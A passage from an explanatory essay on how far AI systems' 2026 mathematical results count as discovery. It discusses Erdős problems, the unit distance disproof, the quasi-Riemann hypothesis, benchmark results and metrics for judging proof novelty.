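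A third test is to compare the proofs. If the system's argument differs from the published one, copying is less likely. An earlier solution to Problem #281 turned up, for example, but the AI had taken a different route. Matching arguments are harder to interpret. Alon's proof and GPT-5's were identical, and so were van Doorn's construction and Aletheia's. But van Doorn posted his after the cutoff of Aletheia's base model, and according to the logs, Aletheia never opened the page. Both constructions used a standard source of neighbouring numbers, such as 8 and 9 or 288 and 289, whose prime factors all appear at least twice. When there is one natural way to do something, independent solvers will both do it that way. A match is therefore stronger evidence of copying when the shared detail is arbitrary, like the labels that some First Proof systems took from Richard Schwartz's paper.

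The tests are most convincing in combination. In August 2025 Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper on gradient descent, a method that minimises a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The paper proved that the function's values fall by less and less at each step if the step size is at most 1/L, where L limits how quickly the slope can change, and that this can fail for steps above 1.75/L. A second version, which the model hadn't seen, closed the gap by proving the guarantee for steps up to 1.75/L. In under 18 minutes GPT-5 Pro proved it up to 1.5/L. The paper was too recent for the training data, the model's log contained no web search, and GPT-5 Pro's proof was quite different from the one in the second version. It is hard to see how the model could have retrieved its proof, although people had already proved a stronger result.

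### Looked up, absorbed or rediscovered

A system can therefore produce an existing answer in three ways. It can look the answer up, as GPT-5 did with the ten problems in October. It can reproduce an argument it learned in training, as GPT-5 probably did with Alon's proof. Or it can work out the argument itself, as Aletheia did with #935.

Looking up an answer is not discovery, except for anything the system adds, such as the missing step for #750. Reproducing a proof absorbed in training isn't discovery either, and it is more misleading because the result looks like original work. Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism". Their most likely example is #1089. The 1981 paper containing the answer never appears in Aletheia's log, but its sequel appears many times.

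A rediscovered result is not new to mathematics, but it is as strong evidence of what a system can do as finding the same result first. Aletheia had no access to van Doorn's comment, so it would presumably have produced the same construction if he had never written it. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard the result was, and Feng and colleagues put the argument for #935 at the level of an exercise for graduate students.

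They also class #397 as a rediscovery, which may give Aletheia too much credit. The log shows that Aletheia didn't copy the 2012 solution from a web page, but that solution had been public for years and could easily have been in the training data. Google could search the data for it, though finding it there wouldn't prove that Aletheia had used it.

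## Known methods combined and new methods invented: the open problems solved in 2026

In 2026 AI systems began to solve problems that specialists had worked on for decades, where a forgotten answer was very unlikely. Sceptics could still object that a system trained on the mathematical literature only rearranges what is already there. Written out, their argument is short:

- Every method in the AI proofs already existed in human mathematics.
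- Arranging existing methods in a new way is not discovery.
- So the systems have discovered nothing.

Any proof breaks down into familiar steps, so a "method" here has to be something on the scale of a named construction. Someone therefore has to check whether a given proof contains only known methods. The claim that combining known methods is not discovery also needs an argument.

### Erdős problem #1196

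A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another. The set {6, 10, 15} is primitive, and so is the set of all primes. Erdős gave each primitive set a score by adding up 1/(n log n) for every number n in it, using natural logarithms. For {6, 10, 15} the score is about 0.16. In 2022, the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman proved that the primes have the highest possible score, about 1.64.

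In 1966 Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if every number in a primitive set is at least x, the score is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. The best bound anyone had proved was about 1.399, also by Lichtman. In April 2026 Liam Price, one of the two friends behind the proof of #728, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt and got back a proof.

The proof depends on chains of divisors that end at 1, such as 12, 4, 2, 1. Each number in a chain divides every number before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. If a random process builds such chains, and the chance of a chain passing through a given number n is 1/(n log n), then the sum of these chances over a primitive set is the average number of its members that a chain hits. This average can't be more than 1, and the sum is also the set's score. To prove the conjecture, it is therefore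 enough to find a random process whose chance of hitting n gets close enough to 1/(n log n) as n grows.

Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, point out that much of the earlier work, starting with Erdős's own, had implicitly used a process of this kind. That process always divides a number by its largest prime factor, so 12 goes to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. In a blog post with the same title, Tao (2026) explains that this rule favours numbers whose largest prime factor is unusually small. This bias raises the bound from 1 to about 1.78, though Lichtman had lowered it to 1.399.

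In the version that Alexeev and colleagues wrote up, the new process divides n by a randomly chosen prime or prime power. It chooses each power of a prime p that divides n, including p itself, with probability log p / log n. For example, it divides 12 by 3 with a probability of 44%, and by 2 or by 4 with a probability of 28% each. These add up to 100% because 12 = 3 × 2 × 2, so log 12 = log 3 + log 2 + log 2. The weights log p are the values of the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool for studying primes. With these weights, one can run the process upwards from 1 so that its chance of hitting n is very close to 1/(n log n), which removes the extra factor.

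The parts were already known, since number theorists routinely use the von Mangoldt function and combinatorialists had long used random chains to study collections of sets in which none contains another. Tao told Scientific American that the people who had studied the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one" (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*).

Commenters on Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #1196* worked out what the wrong turn was through discussion. Tao first described it as moving the problem to a continuous setting, but another contributor objected that Erdős's argument wasn't continuous. Tao then revised his description, saying that earlier methods tracked a number's size and its largest prime factor, while the new one uses all of its prime factors. Lichtman replied that he had long wanted to track the k largest primes, but that this led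 to a complicated k-dimensional optimisation problem. Castelvecchi quotes him comparing the proof to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention".

Alexeev and colleagues call the result a new method and used it to prove several more conjectures. GPT-5.4 Pro proved one of them, #1217, in another autonomous run, and people and AI shared the work on the others. The method also gives a shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem about the primes. By the definitions used here, #1196 was a recombination, since specialists would recognise both the random chain and the von Mangoldt function. But it gave them a tool they had overlooked since 1935 and now use as a single method, so it seems that a recombination can become a new method if it is worth using again.

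Tao at first suspected that the model had been lucky, because close variants of the process don't give the result, and because people try AI on so many Erdős problems and mostly report the successes. The company Arb Research then sent him ten further runs in which it had asked GPT-5.4 Pro not to search the web. After a quick reading, Tao reported that the model claimed a proof in eight of them. Almost all used a random chain of divisors, though none highlighted the von Mangoldt process and two used an interesting alternative. Luck is a poor explanation for that many successes, which also suggest that the problem was easier than it had looked. The published summary of the original run's reasoning never mentions the von Mangoldt function, so it doesn't show where the model got the idea.

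### The unit distance problem

The unit distance problem was far better known. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Placing the points in a row with unit spacing gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2n.

Erdős did better by using a longer distance within the grid. Since 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², a point well inside a large grid has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes these unit distances, which gives nearly 6n pairs. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more pairs. For example, 325 is 1² + 18², 6² + 17² and 10² + 15², so a point well inside the grid has 24 others at a distance of √325.

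The number of partners per point can grow without limit in this way, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is roughly n^(4/3). In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances.

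Each point (a, b) in the plane can be treated as the complex number a + bi. Adding a complex number of length 1 then moves a point by a distance of exactly 1. One such number is (3 + 4i)/5, which comes from the prime 5. With i available, 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5. The prime 13 factors in the same way and gives (5 + 12i)/13. Each extra prime provides more steps of length 1 but also requires a finer grid with more points, and Erdős's bound comes from this trade-off.

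The model used a different number system, a number field of high degree. A number field consists of the ordinary fractions, the solutions of some polynomial equation, and every number that can be made from them by arithmetic. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its numbers. Numbers of the form a + b√5, where a and b are fractions, need two, so they form a field of degree 2. In the right field of high degree, a single prime splits into as many factors as the degree. These factors come in mirror-image pairs, like 2 + i and 2 − i. One factor can be chosen from each pair independently, so the number of steps of length 1 can grow exponentially with the degree.

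The number of points also grows exponentially, but the number of steps from a typical point can still be a fixed power of it. As an invented example, suppose a field of degree 2f gives 2^f steps from a typical point in a set of n = 2^(100f) points. Since 2^f is the hundredth root of 2^(100f), a typical point has about n^0.01 partners at distance 1. The exponent stays at 0.01 however large f becomes, which the conjecture rules out.

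However, the numbers in a field usually become sparser as its degree rises, which cancels the gain. The model avoided this by using infinite towers of fields in which the sparseness stays bounded. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that such towers exist.

Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) got an explicit exponent only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1. One of them, Will Sawin, later raised the exponent to 1.014, according to Senger (2026) in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the disproof that assumes only two earlier published results.

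### What was new about the disproof

Much of the argument was already in the literature. Alon and colleagues explain that mathematicians had counted numbers of length 1 in a fixed number field, and had used infinite towers of fields to construct error-correcting codes and pack spheres. The new step was to let the degree of the field go to infinity in this problem.

Sawin gives one reason specialists had missed it. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one number field and let the set of points grow, but every field then gives the bound Erdős already had, so there is no sign that a better field would help. Improving the bound requires keeping the size limit fixed while increasing the degree of the field. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had tried to build a counterexample from fields of bounded degree. He had considered increasing the degree, but he describes that as "a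 very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

Timothy Gowers misheard the news and spent an evening believing AI had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He doesn't say this is what happened.

Gowers suggests measuring how hard a proof is by the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. For this proof, the hints would include looking for a counterexample and generalising Erdős's grid. Sawin told him that suggesting fields of increasing degree would also help. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and much shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to a closely related Erdős problem.

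Counting hints this way shows that arranging known methods can be discovery. Someone without the hints has to search, and each missing yes-or-no hint doubles the number of possibilities. Twenty missing hints leave about a million combinations, nearly all of which fail. When each method is already in a textbook, finding the combination that works may be most of the difficulty.

People also had a reason not to look for a counterexample, since Erdős and most experts believed the conjecture. The system's training data presumably heavily favored the conjecture too, but according to Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, it spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a group like the nine authors would have found one if they had set out to, but that nobody had any particular reason to assemble such a group.

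The nine differ on how original the work is. Shankar concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas", while Bloom says the construction is, in hindsight, a natural generalisation of Erdős's. Bloom also notes that it brings no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. Gowers says he would without hesitation have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field.

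### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ..., extended to complex values of s. The function is zero at the negative even numbers, and all its other zeros have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that this real part is always 1/2. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that it always stays below some fixed number smaller than 1. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 included a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and a proof of the full hypothesis followed in November.

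The zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many primes there are up to x, and the October result means that its error is never much more than x^(7/8). There are more than 10⁷⁷ primes up to 10⁸⁰, and the error there is at most around 10⁷⁰. The full hypothesis would reduce that to around 10⁴⁰. Before October, nobody had been able to rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

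In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Lichtman calls the proof the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one didn't. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) outlines the proof, which uses the Möbius function. This function is 0 if a number is divisible by a square larger than 1, and otherwise +1 or −1 depending on whether the number has an even or odd number of prime factors. Its values for the numbers from 1 to 10 add up to −1. If the +1s and −1s cancel well enough in long sums, there can be no zeros close to 1.

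Showing this for a single sum is very hard, so the proof puts the sum into a large family of related sums, some of which are nearly copies of it. If the original sum were large, these near-copies would be large too and would raise the family's average, so it is enough to show that the average is small. The proof does this by turning the sums into expressions called cubic Gauss sums. Work by Kubota and Patterson in the 1970s had linked these to a function with a hidden symmetry, and that symmetry converts the problem into one for which number theorists already had a strong bound on averages.

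The outline also suggests why people had expected to need new concepts. The general-purpose bound for cubic families is too weak by itself and can't be improved, so a specialist who tried this obvious tool could reasonably have concluded that the right one didn't exist yet. The right tool did exist, but it applied to a different family, and people had missed the connection. Xie's search found no earlier use of this symmetry to bound sums of the Möbius function.

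The sceptics conflate finding a new truth with finding a new method. Even if every method in the proof was old, nobody knew before October that the zeros stay away from 1. Mathematicians had believed it for more than a century but had no proof. The two premises could establish at most that the systems had invented no methods, which is a narrower claim than that they had discovered nothing.

### Thirty-eight problems from the October release

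Whether AI has invented methods is a question that Ying Xie, of Kennesaw State University, tried to answer for part of the October release. It initially contained 722 manuscripts on 372 families of problems. Xie chose 38 families with well-known problems and had an AI read the material on each one, pick out up to about three important devices, and compare them with earlier work. Each device received one of four grades:

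- **New**: no precedent found, even if the parts are classical.
- **New combination**: established ingredients, in what appears to be a new combination or use.
- **Incremental**: a refinement of an established technique.
- **Unclear**: not enough evidence to decide.

Many of the actual verdicts are mixed, and Xie doesn't count how many fall under each grade. These examples show the range:

| Result | Main device | Verdict in Xie |
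|---|---|---|
| The Unique Games Conjecture | A code that tolerates noise when people use it honestly | New |
| Five colours can't keep all points one unit apart in the plane different | A theorem that replaces arbitrary colourings with well-behaved ones | New |
| Large matrices can be multiplied in about n^(9/4) steps | An inequality that limits the cost without giving a practical algorithm | New as a proof of such a bound |
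| No zeta zeros with real part above 7/8 | A known symmetry, applied to Möbius sums | Combination, leaning new |
| A limit on isolated cycles in polynomial systems of each degree | Known finiteness results, strengthened to cover all such systems at once | Combination |
| Fluid flows that can carry out any computation | Known designs for computing, with a force chosen to fit | Incremental |

The Unique Games device shows what a "new" grade can mean. A Unique Games problem consists of unknowns and conditions, with each condition linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. On a five-hour clock, a condition might be that y is two hours later than x. If all the conditions can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by guessing one value and using the conditions to work out the others.

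The conjecture is that the problem becomes extremely hard when the conditions are slightly inconsistent. If the unknowns can take enough different values, it would be NP-hard even to tell whether nearly all of the conditions can hold together or hardly any can. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

In proofs of this kind, a supposed solution is encoded as a long table, and a verifier checks it in a few random places with some noise added. The noise should rarely affect a correct table but should expose an incorrect one. In a simpler example, if each of 101 random bits is flipped with a probability of 1%, whether there are more ones than zeros changes only about one time in twenty, but whether the number of ones is odd or even changes more than four times in ten. The odd-or-even rule is linear because it only adds up bits,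 while the majority rule is nonlinear. The same noise can therefore disrupt a linear rule while leaving a nonlinear one mostly unaffected.

The new device has a much more elaborate nonlinear rule with a similar property, and is presumably the code that Dana Moshkovitz called bizarre. Xie reports that in 2018 Barak, Kothari and Steurer proposed more complicated tests for the same purpose but couldn't fit them together. The AI proof keeps the simple test and changes the noise. A search found no similar device. If that holds up, the premise that every method already existed is false for this proof. Most of the rest of the proof does come from earlier work, including a theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra.

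### How far to trust the grades

Xie also found constructions that closely resemble earlier work the manuscripts don't cite. The proof about matrix multiplication follows a template Alman and Li published in 2026. For a proof about fast-moving charged particles, the summary of the model's reasoning cites a paper by Cheverry and Ibrahim six times, but the manuscript never mentions it.

The grades can also give the AI too much credit, because a device looks new if the search misses its precedent. An AI assigned the grades, and for some problems it relied on papers it had fetched directly and on what it already knew, without a fresh search. Xie then checked theorem statements and some supporting arguments, but did not independently validate the grades. Mathematicians have usually tried known methods on famous problems many times without success, so new devices are probably more common among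 these 38 than in the other 334 families.

Xie found no new foundational theory comparable to motives or perfectoid spaces, two frameworks that reorganised large parts of number theory and geometry. But Xie was unlikely to find one, because the release consists of solutions to problems that people had already stated, and Xie was looking for devices inside individual proofs. The importance of such frameworks also tends to become clear over years, as other people use them.

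### Do people do anything else?

A common reply to the sceptics is that human mathematicians recombine known methods too. Daniel Litt, one of the nine people who checked the unit distance proof, compares it with Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture. Each settled a well-known problem with a fairly short, clever argument and no large new theory. Nobody says that Dvir and Huang discovered nothing, but that would follow if arranging known methods were not discovery.

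The reply doesn't show that AI systems do everything mathematicians do. The AI proofs used number fields, infinite towers and the symmetry that Kubota and Patterson studied, all of which people had developed, often for quite different purposes. Litt points out that many mathematicians in his area work on long research programmes rather than single problems. None of the results described here is a clear example of an AI starting such a programme or introducing a concept that changed which questions people ask.

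That leaves two useful distinctions. First, some combinations of methods are much harder to find than others, whoever finds them, and Gowers's hints are a way of thinking about that difficulty. Second, solving a stated problem is different from developing ideas that are useful far beyond it. The method from #1196 has gone some way towards the latter, since people have already used it on several other problems, but Tao told Scientific American that its long-term significance was not yet clear.

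Gowers expects AI to soon become very good at building theories and formulating definitions. He also bet in May that AI would solve many problems in ways that are "hard to explain away as easier than expected with hindsight". The Unique Games proof, which came five months later, is a good candidate for such a solution.

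## How new the results are when nobody picks the winners

People heard about the Unique Games proof because it worked. If a company tries a model on a thousand conjectures and it proves three, the public usually hears about the three. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complained that most evidence about AI and research mathematics comes from announcements like these. Adamczewski and Bloom take four gaps in the evidence from his lecture:

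- **Reporting bias.** "Successes are announced and failures are not", so there is a numerator without a denominator.
- **Cost.** Announcements often omit the number of attempts and the computing bill.
- **Human help.** Skilled mathematicians may have steered the model, and their prompts are rarely public.
- **Contamination.** It is often unclear how much of the solution was already in the literature.

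They add a fifth, which is that people rarely try different models on the same problems under the same conditions.

Leaving out the total number of attempts affects judgments of novelty as well as success rates, because a lucky success can look like an insight to a reader who never sees the failures. First Proof avoided most of these gaps by running every system on the same ten problems, but people had already solved those problems.

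### Sixty-eight open problems, chosen in advance

For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom went through the 652 problems still open on his site in August 2026 and picked those that seemed hardest and most interesting. He included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. His selection contains 68 conjectures from 65 problems.

A model has to write a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation, and a separate program checks that the proof establishes exactly the intended statement. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a $300 budget, a 72-hour limit and no human help. It had no internet access, but it could search a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

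A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247. It also disproved a third conjecture for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because a pricing mix-up had given Astra a larger budget than intended. At this success rate, a solution costs roughly $10,000.

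They then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets or different settings. This brought the total to five, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. They also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other 63 conjectures, and every attempt failed.

| Problem | Subject | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | Sets of numbers whose selections all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
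| #74 | Networks that two colours can almost colour | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | Primes that divide the sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #548 | Trees inside networks with many links | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | How many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Two out of 68 is a low score on a deliberately hard test. People had been trying AI on Bloom's list for almost a year, so most of the easier problems had already been solved. Astra may also have found arguments that it couldn't put into Lean within the budget, especially if they relied on standard theorems that Mathlib lacks. Even so, an earlier and less selective test had a similar success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom report that George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available in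 one Lean collection. It settled nine, about 2.5%.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, a quarter of the total in about two months, according to the running list for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. Many of these solutions were in OpenAI's October release. But the 17 can't be compared with Astra's two, because they include solutions by anyone, at any cost and after any number of attempts.

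### The oldest problem on the list

Problem #1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. This set has 16 possible selections, including the empty one, and their sums run from 0 to 15. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also gives 16 different sums, but its largest number is 7 instead of 8.

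Erdős wanted to know how small the largest number can be in a set of n numbers like this. There are 2ⁿ selections, and their sums must be different whole numbers between 0 and n times the largest number, so the largest number must be at least roughly 2ⁿ/n. Using powers of 2 makes the largest number exactly half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that it can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Before Astra, the best known sets had brought the fraction down to about 0.22.

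Astra showed that there is no such floor. For any fraction, however small, some set gets below it. The argument constructs larger and larger matrices of fractions whose determinants shrink towards zero, and turns them into sets of numbers with the required property. In its present form, it doesn't show how large a set has to be to get below a given fraction. An older theorem by Erdős and Leo Moser still requires the largest number to be at least a fixed multiple of 2ⁿ/√n.

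Bloom found the proof more natural after he restated it in terms of lattices. He and Adamczewski don't say whether its central idea has a precedent. They describe their summaries of all five solutions as placeholders until experts have properly digested the proofs.

The proof of #548 is easier to follow. A tree is a connected network with no loops. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every possible tree with k points, if n is at least k. When k is 3, this means that if there are more than n/2 links, two of them must share a point. This is true because n points allow at most n/2 links that share no points. For larger k, specialists had proved many special cases but not the whole conjecture.

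Astra's proof goes through every possible order of the network's n points and, for each order, counts the links at the first point. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! orders and each of the m links has two ends, so the total is 2m(n − 1)!. Induction shows that if the network lacks some tree with k points, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing both by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a network with more links than that contains every tree with k points.

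The proof counts one thing in two ways, a standard technique that students learn. People had failed since 1962 to find the right thing to count. A historian of the problem might call the proof a known method well applied or a new line of argument, and the success rate can't show which description is right.

### Several routes to one theorem

Problem #126 concerns the primes that divide at least one sum of two numbers from a set of n different whole numbers. For example, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 have sums of 3, 4 and 5, so the primes are 2, 3 and 5. In 1934 Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the number of primes grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked for a better bound. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n. Ignoring constant factors, this raises the guaranteed number of primes for a set of a million numbers from about 14 to about 1,000.

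Astra's four proofs of this problem contain three distinct arguments, which give powers of n with exponents 1/8, 1/3 and 1/2. The six disproofs of #74 also contain three distinct arguments, while the two disproofs of #1 are essentially the same. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that these are first impressions from a superficial look.

A model reproducing one hidden proof from its training data would probably give much the same proof every time. This model produced three arguments of different strengths, which fits better with working out a proof afresh. Luck is also a poor explanation for ten successes in ten attempts.

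The same facts suggest that #126 was easier than it looked, as the repeated proofs of #1196 suggested for that problem. All three arguments are reasonably short and use elementary methods, so the problem could be solved in several ways, all of which specialists had missed. Problems #548 and #571, each of which Astra solved in one of three attempts, may have been closer to the limit of what it could do. Someone who tried each of these only once could have reported a breakthrough or a failure, depending on the run.

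### Two hundred conjectures drawn at random

Bloom picked his problems himself, though he did so before anyone knew which ones AI could solve. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, used a random sample instead. They collected conjectures from recent papers on the preprint server arXiv, used language models to filter out those that didn't seem to be open, and drew 200 papers at random, with one conjecture from each.

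OpenAI models then worked on the conjectures in up to three passes. GPT-5.6 Sol received the full paper and could search the web. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the unresolved conjectures, with the first attempt included, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that were still unresolved. Each pass typically cost between $0.41 and $1.71 per conjecture.

The models claimed to settle 125 of the 200 problems, 70 with counterexamples and 55 with proofs. When a new instance of the same model reviewed each answer, 84% passed, but no expert checked any of them. The new instance may repeat the first one's mistakes. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as a rate of newly solved problems.

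The reviewing model also rated how original the counterexamples were. It classed about 60% of those from the first two passes as "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would already have them on a list of things to try, and the rest as standard constructions. Astra Pro's six counterexamples refuted conjectures that had already survived two rounds of easier ideas, and the reviewing model rated five of the six as non-trivial modifications of known examples.

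Some counterexamples refuted only the wording of a conjecture. Suppose someone conjectured that every network of a certain kind has a link whose removal leaves it connected. A single point with no links refutes that statement, but the person who made it would not have had that case in mind. The models offered a one-point network as a counterexample to one actual conjecture and the trivial group, which has only one element, for another. Their answers sometimes listed the small changes to the conjecture that would rule out the counterexample.

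The proofs varied just as much. Some conjectures turned out to have been settled in another preprint or in a later revision of the paper the team had collected. Nine of the proofs that passed review belonged to this group, though three of the nine gave an independent argument. Others followed almost immediately from published theorems. A third group of proofs looked original to Jenne and colleagues, who were not specialists in those subjects.

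Seven of Astra Pro's eleven proofs built on partial results from the earlier passes, and the other four took a different approach. But long lists of partial results didn't predict success, and according to one of Astra Pro's answers, a central inequality in the previous attempt was false.

The models rarely introduced concepts of their own. Of the 410 answers across the three passes, 340 contained no new definition. This is only a rough measure of originality, because a proof can be original without defining anything new, and even a trivial proof can contain many new definitions.

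Claiming to settle 125 of 200 conjectures is very different from solving two of 68, partly because Lean checked the two solutions, while only their own author judged the 125. Mathematicians had also spent decades on many of Bloom's problems, whereas a conjecture at the end of a recent paper may be one that its authors never seriously tried to prove. A high success rate on such conjectures would be useful to mathematicians, but it would be weaker evidence of discovery than a single solution to a problem that many people had tried and failed to solve.

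### Measuring surprise

Neither test measured novelty directly. Jenne and colleagues relied on an AI's opinion, as Xie did for the October release. Another judge might have answered differently, whereas a fixed formula would at least give the same answer every time.

Somani (2026), in *PriorProof*, scores a Lean proof by how surprising its ingredients are. Lean records every definition and earlier theorem that a finished proof uses. PriorProof drops the routine ones and groups the rest into families, roughly according to where they sit in Mathlib. It then goes to an older copy of the library, finds the 32 theorems with the most similar statements, and uses their proofs to estimate how likely each family was to appear. The score is

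S = w₁(−log q₁) + w₂(−log q₂) + ...

Here q₁ is the estimated probability of the first family and w₁ is its weight, and so on for the others. A family that was certain to appear adds nothing, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, while an unlikely one adds a lot.

Each probability is a weighted average. For theorems in topology, the 32 similar theorems get 90% of the weight. Broader parts of the library get the other 10%, so that a family doesn't get a probability of zero just because none of the 32 used it.

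An invented example is the theorem that the first n odd numbers add up to n², with every family given a weight of 1. One proof adds the numbers one at a time. It uses "finite sums" (probability 0.4) and "rules of algebra" (probability 0.5). Using natural logarithms, its score is 0.92 + 0.69, or about 1.6.

A second proof arranges dots in a square, using "finite sums" and "sizes of grids". None of the 32 similar theorems used grids, but grids make up a tenth of the ingredients in the broader parts of the library. The probability of grids is therefore 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the proof scores 0.92 + 4.61, or about 5.5. PriorProof would rate this proof as much less standard, even though it is ancient, because it compares the proof only with what was in Mathlib.

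The score is also easy to inflate. A pointless detour through a family with a probability of 0.001 would add 6.9 to the first proof's score, bringing it to 8.5, higher than the second's. PriorProof also scores each family separately, so it can't detect an unexpected connection between two familiar ones. This is a serious weakness for judging AI proofs, because many of the best results of 2026 were recombinations.

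Somani tested PriorProof's score on 76 pairs of human-written topology proofs. Three mathematicians judged which proof in each pair took the less standard route, and the score matched the majority's choice on 53 pairs, or 70%. The mathematicians were unanimous on only 49. A small language model, GPT-5 mini, matched the majority on 60, although the difference between it and PriorProof could be due to chance. PriorProof's advantage is that anyone can see which ingredients produced a high score. Somani says it is not an originality detector and recommends using it to choose which proofs an expert should look at.

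### How much Mathlib leaves out

*Proof Perplexity* (Das and Banerjee, 2026) assumes that a routine proof step should be easy to recover. It gives each step a recoverability between 0 and 1, which is the lower of two numbers. One depends on how easily an automated prover can rebuild the step from Mathlib, and the other on how closely the step resembles what is already in Mathlib. The surprise of a step is minus the logarithm of its recoverability. The perplexity of the whole proof is the exponential of the average surprise, with larger steps counting for more. For example, a proof with two steps of equal size and recoverabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4.

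They applied this to a proof by Claude from August 2026, three months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's proof shows that more than two-thirds of the zeta function's non-trivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. It scored 388 out of a possible 501, and 1,992 of its 2,399 steps had the lowest possible recoverability.

One of the steps with the maximum surprise was an inequality that John von Neumann published in 1937. Nobody had yet added it to Mathlib, so the prover couldn't recover it. Das and Banerjee therefore treat the score as a measure of what can't be recovered from Mathlib, not as a count of new ideas. But the method did give a high surprise to an inequality that Anthropic had singled out as the new ingredient, so it may still help a reader decide where to look for new ideas.

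Porto tried to automate the whole judgment. His program, AViD Journal, translates a paper's theorems into Lean and tests whether simple automatic tactics can prove them. It then searches for earlier versions in Mathlib and in two collections that together hold some 17 million published statements. If it finds the same theorem in Mathlib, it can compare the two proofs by the earlier results they use. The distance between them is

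1 − (results used in both proofs) / (results used in either proof)

Two proofs that the square root of 2 is irrational shared 5 of 18 results, which gives a distance of 0.72. This is above Porto's threshold of 0.5 for calling two proofs different.

Porto then tried two famous proofs that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid's multiplies primes together and adds 1, while Euler's uses an infinite sum. Mathematicians would call them different, but in Lean both became a call to the same Mathlib theorem, so the program had almost nothing left to compare. Porto concludes that the program measures the distance between formalisations, not between ideas. The translation can also go wrong earlier, in the statement of the theorem. When he checked the seven papers that his program had successfully put into Lean, three of the translations did not faithfully state the original theorem.

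### Euclid, proved again

Researchers can also look for something new in AI proofs by comparing them with human proofs of the same theorems. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, asked three models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, using only Euclid's definitions, his assumptions and earlier propositions. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

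For each proposition, Li and colleagues compared pairs of proofs by dividing the number of earlier results cited in both by the number cited in at least one. A score of 1 means the two proofs cited the same results, and 0 means they had none in common. Proofs from different Opus runs had an average similarity of 0.68 with one another, but only 0.37 with the human proofs in Thomas Heath's translation.

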